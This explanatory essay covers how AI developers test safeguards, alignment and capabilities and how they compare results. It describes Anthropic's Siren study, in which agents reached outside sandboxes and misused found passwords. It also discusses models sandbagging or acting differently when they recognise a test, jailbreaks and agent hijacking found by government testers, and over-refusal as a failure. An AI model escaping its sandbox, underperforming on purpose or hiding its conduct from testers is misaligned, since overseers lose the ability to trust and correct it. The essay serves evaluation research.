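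Developers also learn a lot from informal testing that produces no score. Anthropic researchers who assessed Claude Opus 4 found improvised prompts and small one-off tests very informative, but large standardised tests were much easier to document. Published figures therefore tend to come from tests that are easy to write up.

### Designing a test of safeguards

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several layers of protection, including training the model, enforcing rules while people use it and looking for new kinds of misuse. Testers have to decide which layers to leave on. Testing the model alone shows how well its training holds, while testing the finished product shows what a user could obtain. A product can pass because its filter blocked an answer the model would have given, and that protection is lost if someone offers the model without the filter.

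The harmful requests should come from the developer's usage rules and cover several levels of severity, so that an average of mild failures doesn't hide a few very dangerous ones. Testers also need to define a successful attack. They can count answers that break the rules in tone but contain nothing useful, answers with working details, or both.

The attacker's assumed effort matters at least as much. A safeguard might face an ordinary user who asks directly, someone who copies a known jailbreak, or a skilled team with several weeks to work. Passing the first test is only weak evidence that it would pass the third. OpenAI's figure of 99.5% for GPT-5 on prompts about non-violent crime came from known jailbreaks, so it can't show how the model would fare against new ones. The number of attempts also matters. A safeguard that holds 99% of the time has about a 63% chance of failing at least once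 in 100 independent attempts.

A model can pass all these tests by refusing every request. Such a model would also turn away nurses asking about overdoses and engineers trying to protect their own networks. Testers therefore add a second set of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, and count each refusal as a failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 pairs harmful requests with benign ones in this way. Both scores need to come from the same version of the model with the same settings, because a developer can usually improve either score by making the other worse.

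The same two errors occur in monitoring. In June 2026 Anthropic began having Claude check each conversation for signs of harm right after answering. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Claude Fable 5 this caught 78% of the conversations that a slower, costlier classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures don't include harmful conversations that both methods missed.

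Even a false-positive rate of 1% can also produce far more false flags than correct ones when misuse is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the system flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. That may be tolerable here, because the system only passes conversations on for review, but it would be a poor basis for blocking users automatically.

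### Why refusals and single prompts mislead

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published guidance called *Building strong safety evaluations*. Much of it is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Its main example of a measure that can lack construct validity is refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines.

A model that declined every message about suicide and self-harm would get a perfect refusal score, but it would give a person in danger no support and no direction towards human help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." A better test grades the content of the reply. Deciding what a good reply contains takes clinical knowledge, so Anthropic wants subject experts to help design the tests. In biology and cybersecurity,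 it expects a good answer to help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the operational details.

Tests that use single prompts miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from the guidance in which a user disguises a romance scam as a search for a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks innocent alone, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has another model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

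That rule is strict, and it makes the score depend on conversation length. If turns were independent, a model with a 2% chance of a bad reply on each turn would fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations. Turns aren't independent, since a user who is escalating makes later turns harder than earlier ones. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of turns. Simulated users add uncertainty because they may be more patient, articulate or obvious than real people. Anthropic advises checking wellbeing tests against real usage where possible.

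Smaller choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open and how the answer options are ordered, can also change the scores. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, so a model could give the approved answer from memory. The guidance separates tests that observe how a model behaves from causal tests, which change one thing and measure the difference. Anthropic published a good example of a causal test eleven days later.

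### Siren and the effect of stating the rules

Siren tests whether an AI agent will leave its sandbox, the closed area of a computer where it is allowed to work. Anthropic built 26 sandboxes from five common tools and put an easily found flaw or configuration mistake in each, so that the test measures the agent's willingness to leave more than its skill at escaping. The agent gets a routine maintenance task, which is sometimes impossible to finish from inside. Something useful is outside the sandbox, such as a password, a file or a copy of a web service. The instructions may tell the agent to search everywhere or to hurry, but they never permit it to leave. A second, sealed sandbox surrounds the first, so an escape does no damage.

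Anthropic ran more than 1,700 scenarios on six Claude models that lacked the protections in customers' versions. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives the most detailed account of the results. The results for the four most recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, were as follows.

| What Anthropic counted | Set-up | Share of scenarios |
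|---|---|---|
| Reached or looked outside the sandbox | No rules stated | 21–32% |
| Reached or looked outside the sandbox | Prompt described the sandbox and gave six rules | About 2% or less |
| Reached or looked outside the sandbox | Agent had two tools for reporting flaws | 1.1–10% |
| Misused what it found there | No rules stated | 0.6–1.6% |
| Misused what it found there | Rules, reporting tools and a filter on commands | 0% |

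The models were the same in every row. Stating the rules cut the first rate by roughly a factor of ten or more. One rule forbade reading the host machine's files outside the workspace, and another required the agent to stop and tell someone if its task needed access it didn't have. The older Claude Mythos 5 responded less well, still going outside the workspace in almost a quarter of scenarios with the rules in place.

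An agent that looks outside its boundary may simply be thorough if nobody has told it where the boundary lies, but it is disobeying if it has read the rules. The higher figure is more relevant to customers who install an agent with little thought, and the lower figure to those who write careful instructions. A developer could make the same model look careless or well behaved by publishing only one of the figures without the prompt.

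The wording of the task also had an effect. Anthropic reran scenarios after removing the deadlines, the phrases about searching and access, or all of the tempting text. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*, a Japanese account of the study, reports that the phrases about searching widely and thoroughly may have led models to reach outside the sandbox.

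Which event was counted made a similar difference. Misuse meant using what lay outside in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow, typically by taking a password and running a command with it. Claude Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. Some press reports presented these misuse rates as escape rates. For instance, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reprints Anthropic's announcement with the 21–32% figure, then gives the rate at which the newer models fell for the trap as 0.6 to 1.6%.

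Siren also tested a safeguard, the filter that checks an agent's commands in Claude Code's automatic mode. When Anthropic replayed the episodes of misuse, the filter blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96 to 100% of cases. Anthropic had tuned the filter on those same episodes, so the score is probably too high. The replay also covered only typed commands, while some of Claude Code's tools, including its file readers, bypass the filter. With the full set of protections in place, two models' completion rates fell by about nine percentage points on tasks that could be done without leaving the sandbox.

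After its models broke into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. It said it had needed extra layers, including explicit boundaries in the prompt.

### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often the model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. This count is a minimum, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

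In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Versions of a model tested at different points in training can therefore differ both in how they behave and in how often they recognise a test.

Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It found signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples but in none of the counterfactual samples, which were altered for comparison. Something about the sandbagging set-up probably led the model to recognize the test. If so, good conduct in those samples is weak evidence of how the model would act under the same incentive in ordinary use.

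Siren had the same difficulty. The four recent models raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The recent models also misbehaved least, and Anthropic's researchers don't know whether their caution came from suspicion or from training.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Siren co-author Oscar O'Rahilly said that in other Anthropic experiments Claude may have kept to its limits better when it took the situation to be real, according to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026). A model that believes it is in an exercise might treat breaking out as part of the game. Testers therefore can't correct a score by assuming that test awareness always improves it. They also can't just discard the transcripts that mention a test,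 because the more extreme scenarios are likely to be both the most suspicious and the most tempting. A sounder method is to vary the realism of a scenario and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Sandbagging especially threatens capability tests, because a low score can exempt a model from stronger protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises a 2026 Anthropic risk report that considers whether a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Humans could also instruct it to underperform. One check is to train the model further on similar tasks with correct answers. If its score stays low, a lack of ability is the more likely explanation.

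The usual remedy for evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic has begun to base scenarios on real internal transcripts and run them on realistic infrastructure. This is difficult to do well. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from the UK government's AISI, describes a test in which an open-source agent, OpenClaw, was placed in a sandbox on AISI's own research platform. Although the testers had taken countermeasures beforehand, the agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of their research.

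Realism also makes results harder to compare. A convincing scenario is full of irrelevant files, half-finished messages and people with their own habits, any of which might affect the result. Competitors also can't run a scenario built from one company's private transcripts.

### Training until the tests pass

Developers run many of the same tests on successive checkpoints of a model, fix the problems they find and test again. For example, Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Opus 4 followed dangerous instructions too readily. It then discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training data meant to prevent this, and several further rounds of training mostly suppressed the behaviour.

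A critic of the Opus 4 assessment argued in 2025 that a pass is uninformative if a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes and then releases it, because the released model will pass whatever its real character. The model might be well behaved in general, might have learned good conduct only in situations that resemble the tests, or might recognise the tests and behave well while they last. The system card would look much the same in all three cases.

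Selecting among versions can cause the problem even without training on the test questions. Suppose a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests 20 faulty versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Successive checkpoints of one model aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

Anthropic researchers who had worked on the assessment replied that the objection misdescribed their process. They had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but not on copies of a fixed alignment test. Testers changed their probes as they looked for new ways to draw out bad behaviour. When one test had guided the training, the researchers gave more weight to others. They had also examined early checkpoints and similar older models. A model that was hiding bad intentions would probably have shown signs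 of it at some point, for example by misbehaving only in the most realistic scenarios.

One of the researchers also argued that Opus 4 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour without its written reasoning sometimes showing it. That argument depends on the reasoning staying candid, which is one reason it matters that Anthropic reported, with Claude Opus 4.5, that it still avoided training on its models' written reasoning. The argument also weakens as models improve.

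The reply answers only the crudest version of the charge, that a company trains a model on the test questions, and the researchers conceded as much. They had kept no strict separation between tests that guided training and tests that judged the result. Changing the probes postpones the problem, because a company can also keep adjusting a model until its best testers run out of ideas. The researchers also said they had never offered the assessment as proof that the model was safe.

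A pass is therefore the strongest evidence when the test had the least influence on the model. A developer can hold some tests back until the end, or give outside evaluators time to run tests that its own staff have never seen. Siren will need similar safeguards. Anthropic had already added examples of good conduct to its training before the newer models achieved their low misuse rates, and The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* reports that the company is now making Siren part of its testing before each release. If Siren's scores begin to guide training, a low misuse rate on it will be weaker evidence of how an agent behaves in other kinds of sandboxes.

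Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on more than its alignment assessment to argue that the company's models are unlikely to sabotage its work. It also cites Anthropic's experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty of producing a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned.

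## What comparisons between developers are for

People compare developers' tests for at least six reasons: to find what a company's own tests miss, hold developers to account, apply the same safety limit to every developer, help buyers and governments choose, track progress at the frontier, and improve the tests. A comparison that serves one aim can be useless for another. An attack that exposes a serious flaw in one model may not help rank it against a competitor, and a fair ranking can fail to show that a model is too dangerous to meet a safety limit.

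### Finding blind spots and improving the tests

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both cited blind spots as a reason. Anthropic argued that designing a scenario involves so many choices that no single team can explore all the useful ones.

Government testers serve the same aim. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's testing body, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic also gave government researchers access to its models, and CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the researchers found a range of new vulnerabilities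 and attack techniques across the two companies.

One convincing example is enough to reveal a blind spot. OpenAI didn't need to know whether a competitor's agent had the same flaws before fixing its own. Testers looking for blind spots can also work under conditions that would make a ranking unreliable. UK AISI had two advantages over real attackers when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards. It could read the reasoning of the company's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. A developer that gave its testers less access would probably receive fewer reports, even if its safeguards were no better.

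Running a test on an unfamiliar model can also reveal faults in the test. Developers build their scenarios, scoring instructions and software around their own models, so a competitor's model may fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic reported that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its tools. OpenAI re-examined some of its own evaluations and concluded that more standardised testing software would make future exercises easier. The most useful comparison for finding such faults runs two developers' tests of the same behaviour on the same models. If the results differ, testers can read the transcripts to find out whether the model, the scenario or the grader caused the difference, which final scores alone wouldn't show.

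### Holding developers to account

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims to make safety practices "visible and comparable", so that companies raise their standards to protect their reputations. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

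This kind of comparison needs the same questions for every company and evidence that outsiders can check. The companies don't need to run the same tests, because much of the Index is about conduct, such as whether a company assesses a risk, brings in outside testers and publishes what they find. A careful developer can therefore earn a good grade for its risk assessment while building a very dangerous model.

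Gaps in the evidence are a bigger problem. The panel relies on public documents and a voluntary survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of the eight companies took part in the survey for the December 2025 edition. The reviewers therefore knew more about some companies than others, and a low grade could partly reflect a company's lack of disclosure.

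The most serious finding of the 2026 edition was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anyone can check this without comparing companies, by reading the old and new versions of each company's policy. Comparisons between developers are useful for showing what is feasible. Once one developer publishes a full account of its tests, others will find it harder to claim that they can't.

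### One safety limit for every developer

The Future of Life Institute also recommends that OpenAI make its capability thresholds measurable and "externally enforceable". An outside body that enforced the same limit on every developer would need to test each model at its strongest. Using the same harness for every model could understate what some of them can do and wrongly place them within the limit, even though it might seem fairer.

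Suppose a regulator requires extra protections for any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. In a shared harness, model A solves 40% and model B solves 45%, so both are below the threshold. In a harness that suits model A better, it solves 60%, while model B still solves 45%. An attacker would use the better harness, so model A needs the protections, even though in the shared harness it scored below the threshold and looked less capable than model B.

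Testers can still treat developers equally by using the same tasks and limit and assuming an attacker with the same skill, time and money, while looking for the best harness for each model. But the resulting scores don't form a controlled comparison, which requires the tasks, scoring, budget and harness to be the same for every model or fixed in advance. If model A scores 60% and model B 45%, some of the difference may be because the testers have more experience with model A. A regulator can accept this uncertainty if both models are far from the limit, but a buyer can't if they want to know which model is better.

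### Choosing a model and tracking the frontier

Governments already publish comparisons to influence which models people use. In September 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and warned that their security weaknesses and censorship could pose risks to application developers, consumers and US national security. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and the DeepSeek models did worse on almost every benchmark, according to MeriTalk.

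This aim requires a controlled comparison, because a developer can choose tests on which its model does well. DeepSeek's report on a later model, DeepSeek V4, showed it roughly level with leading US models. CAISI then ran benchmarks that the report had left out, and V4 did worse on some tests of reasoning and agentic work. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them based on the results.

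The choice of benchmarks can be biased even if it is made in advance. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A reader who distrusts the choice of tests can still learn from the individual results if CAISI publishes enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

Buyers also care about cost as well as overall ranking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap US model, on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the task, V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more. Buyers also need results for the finished product with its safeguards in place.

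To track the frontier, testers have to repeat the same measurement as new models appear. They can then express a difference in scores as a delay, as CAISI did when it put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the leading US models. A model can be further behind in one field than in another. CAISI placed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, but level in cyber with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

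The delay matters for safety because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CAISI notes that users who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. The delay therefore gives a rough estimate of how long governments and companies have to prepare before an ability first released behind a company's safeguards becomes available without them.

### The three claims in OpenAI's playbook

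*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, OpenAI's May 2026 recommendations for outside evaluators, similarly matches methods to aims. It divides the claims that evaluators make into three kinds and lists the evidence for each.

| Claim | Set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability under strong elicitation:** a system can do a certain kind of task when testers draw out its best credible performance | The strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness and tools, elicitation advice, effort allowed, tokens, cost and time, and why the set-up is a credible stand-in for the claimed ability |
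| **Controlled comparison:** one system outperforms another under shared conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones chosen beforehand | Tasks, tools, scoring method, harness, budget, efficiency or cost, and known limitations |
| **Safeguard robustness:** a system's protections are sufficient against a certain attack or behaviour | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | How testers defined the attack or behaviour, which safeguards were on, the attack strategy, the harness, and the budget or effort allowed |

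OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks, deliberate underperformance and reward hacking (getting credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task).

A capability claim supports a decision about a safety limit only if the testers tried hard enough. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a lower bound. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $5, the average cost per success is $250, which could be cheap for a criminal despite the low success rate.

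OpenAI cites METR's measurement of time horizons as an example of a sound comparative set-up. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR uses the same tasks and scoring method for every model in a batch, with a small set of reusable harnesses. When it added tasks and changed its testing software, it announced the change and retested models in the new set-up. OpenAI also accepts comparisons in which each model uses its own best harness, but wants evaluators to label them as comparisons of whole systems.

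Safeguard tests have to match the skill and resources of the attackers they simulate. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied it throughout longer conversations. Simple prompts might not have shown how severe the attack was. But OpenAI also warns that giving testers too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

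The playbook doesn't cover behaviour evaluations because, according to a footnote, researchers need to do more work on how the choice of harness affects them. This is a large omission, since the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic dealt mainly with behaviour. It is also unclear how the rule about testing a model at its strongest would apply to them. Testers could search for the worst thing a model will do, or estimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, and the two results could differ widely.

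OpenAI has an interest in how evaluations are run, since outside evaluators test its models and publish the results. It suggests the open-source command-line version of Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents, although a harness from one competitor may suit that competitor's models best. It also asks evaluators of its own models to run at least a baseline test in Codex. That could raise OpenAI's scores on tests that customers care about, as well as its scores for dangerous abilities, which could oblige the company to add protections. The advice is sound, but an evaluator comparing several developers should check a Codex result against at least one harness that none of them built.

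### The case against ranking

One objection to rankings is that safety decisions depend on absolute levels of risk. A ranking of nine models doesn't show which of them, if any, are safe enough to release. In the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic came first with a C+, but even it got only a D+ for "existential safety", which concerns the control of far more powerful systems. Z.ai ranked above Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 points to 0.87, a difference that shouldn't affect any decision.

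Rankings can also encourage companies to aim for slightly better than their competitors. If all developers lower their standards together, the order stays the same while the risk grows. Some companies have already made their pledges to pause conditional on what competitors do.

A second objection is that published rankings encourage developers to game them. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard measures popularity, not safety, but developers have strong commercial reasons to do well on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data from about two million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best result.

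In early 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Meta tested 43 in total, including those on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta in its summary, but adds that the developer with 27 private versions then released one model publicly, which ranked second.

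Choosing the best score from several versions of a model raises the published score even if the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the margins of error of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that picks its best score benefits from this noise. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 11 points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard deviations above the true value, so a developer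 that entered 27 identical copies of a model could expect its best score to be about 22 points too high.

LMArena estimates a smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible because a score based on more votes contains less luck. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave larger gains, but their April paper is inconsistent about the size. A summary gives about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The size matters because, on the usual Elo scale, which chess also uses, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, but one with an 11-point lead wins only about 52%. LMArena's figure is probably closer to the effect of luck alone, though even a small gain can move a model up several places because the scores are so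 close together.

LMArena also argued that the gain disappears as new users vote, and that helping developers find their best model is useful. New votes correct for luck, but not for a model that has learned to please this particular group of voters. Private tests give developers access to users' prompts, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a related test, while one trained without any won 23.5%. The extra data gave limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that the leaderboard score would rise by as much.

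The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic groups and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena was defending its own leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its models there.

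### Who sets the pass mark

If nobody compares developers, each one sets its own pass mark. Anthropic decided how much uplift in planning a biological weapon was acceptable, and OpenAI decides what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice. The Future of Life Institute finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Developers can also change a pass mark when it becomes inconvenient, as four of them did with their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reads the Index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

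This is a strong argument for comparing developers but a weaker one for ranking them. An outside body can test every model against the same limit and publish how far each one is above or below it. That would answer the objection about absolute levels, but it wouldn't stop people from ranking developers. The *AI Safety Index* grades companies against absolute standards, yet its list of findings begins with which companies "stay on top".

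A common limit wouldn't prevent gaming either, because a developer could still submit many versions of a model and release one that passes by luck. It would help to adopt the remedies Singh and colleagues proposed for Chatbot Arena, which were to publish every score, including those of versions the developer withdraws, and to limit how many private versions each developer can test at once, for example to three.

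The leaderboard, now called Arena, had adopted neither proposal a year later. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several private versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. But if Arena tested a model before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score published before the model's general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

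## Fixing the conditions of the test

Before the first run, testers decide which checkpoint of the model to test, whether to use the helpful-only or the released version, and which safeguards to leave on. They also choose the reasoning setting, the tools and harness, the token budget, how many attempts count, and whether to access the model through the developer's API or a consumer product. Most of these choices have more than one defensible answer, so two careful developers can publish different scores on the same tasks even if their models are equally capable.

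### Which version of the model

Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to change the model. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and noted, according to OpenAI, that if it had found significant risks, the best time to act on them would already have passed. Testing the final checkpoint measures the version people will use, which matters because late training can raise or lower scores. If one company reports results from an early checkpoint and another from a final one, readers can mistake the effect of this mismatch for an ordinary difference in ability. They can detect the mismatch only if both companies publish version names or dates.

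The helpful-only version is suited to testing what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards, and the released version to testing what a customer gets. But the helpful-only version sometimes scores lower, as GPT-5's did on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 scored 58.3% on the same test in its ordinary version and 46.0% in its helpful-only version. xAI's Grok 4, which SecureBio lists in a single version, scored 51.4%, so whether it ranks above or below o3 depends on which version of o3 is used.

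Whichever version they use, testers also need to count refusals. Anthropic monitored for refusals in Claude Opus 4's hacking tests and found that they hadn't lowered the model's performance.

### Scores before and after safeguards

Suppose model A can correctly answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses nine requests in ten, while model B can correctly answer only 8% and never refuses. With safeguards on, each correctly answers 8% of the questions. If someone finds a reliable jailbreak or steals the models' weights, A answers 80% and B still answers 8%. A score taken with safeguards on can't distinguish the two models, and one taken with them off doesn't show how much help an ordinary user could get.

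Developers used to differ in whether they reported results with safeguards, without them, or both. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, compared the companies' reports. OpenAI gave results for o1 both before and after safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards in place. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards. Comparing Anthropic's figures with Google's would have meant comparing a model that seldom refused with one that refused as usual, which would make Google's model look less dangerous regardless of what the two could do.

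Bowen and colleagues themselves also tried to measure both capability and compliance. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they tested capability with multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP that were harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

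| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 were about equally accurate on chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with requests for that information far more often. The researchers acknowledge that their cut-offs for concern, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, were arbitrary. The exercise is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of the risk.

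This comparison describes early 2025. The argument comes from a March 2025 paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, and the models compared are older. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes capability tests on a version without safeguards, separate tests of refusals and jailbreaks, and scores for resisting prompt injection with and without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card also includes tests with and without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic had tested helpful-only models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, but Google DeepMind mentioned no such test.

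A newer difficulty is that "after safeguards" can mean several things. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations resembling real use, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and counted the rewritten answers that broke OpenAI's rules. The company warns that these figures leave out the layers of protection outside the model. If a competitor measured its finished product with every filter running, both companies could truthfully call their results post-safeguard, but the competitor's would probably look better.

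Safeguards can also differ between customers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 only to trusted cyber defenders, and its classifiers flag these customers' suspicious exchanges without blocking them, according to *Section 3* of online notes on the model's system card.

### The reasoning setting

Developers let customers choose how long a model reasons before it answers. The highest setting is appropriate for measuring the most a model can do, and the default for measuring what most customers get. The effect of this setting on the score varies a lot.

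In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at four settings on CORE-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent gets the code and data behind a published scientific paper and has to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. From the lowest setting to the highest, GPT-5.4 solved 36, 37, 38 and 38 of 39 tasks, but there was little room for improvement. On a second set of 19 tasks from other fields, it solved 16, 17, 17 and 19.

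More reasoning can also cost a lot for a small gain. On a test of long coding projects run by Snorkel AI, a company that publishes benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 16.3% of the stages at a very high reasoning setting and 14.8% at a medium one. The higher setting cost $3.87 per stage, almost three times as much as the medium one. The two runs used different versions of Codex, so the reasoning setting may not account for all of the difference in score or cost.

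Less prominent settings, such as verbosity, matter too. GPT-5's launch announcement reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified at medium verbosity, but OpenAI ran the same benchmark at maximum verbosity for its safety tests. Someone comparing GPT-5 with a competitor could therefore use either of two scores.

### Tools and harness

Tools can change what a test measures. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a web browser for a set of questions about faulty laboratory procedures, and the agent scored higher than the company's other models. To stop it from looking up the answers, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, ran a program to flag cheating and reviewed the flagged runs by hand. A developer that allowed browsing without these checks might instead measure how well its model searches. Removing the browser would avoid this problem but understate what a user with a browser could do.

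The harness can matter even more. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran many models on CORE-Bench in a harness called CORE-Agent so that outsiders could compare them. In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini tried some Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code instead, and the leaderboard's team checked his results. The team published the scores on 3 December in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

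| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four in one harness and the worst in the other. Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score in Claude Code and cost about half as much to run, $87 compared with $169, according to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page. After the team corrected grading errors in eight tasks and dropped one that had become impossible, the model's score there rose again, to 95%.

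The team didn't know why the harness mattered so much. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

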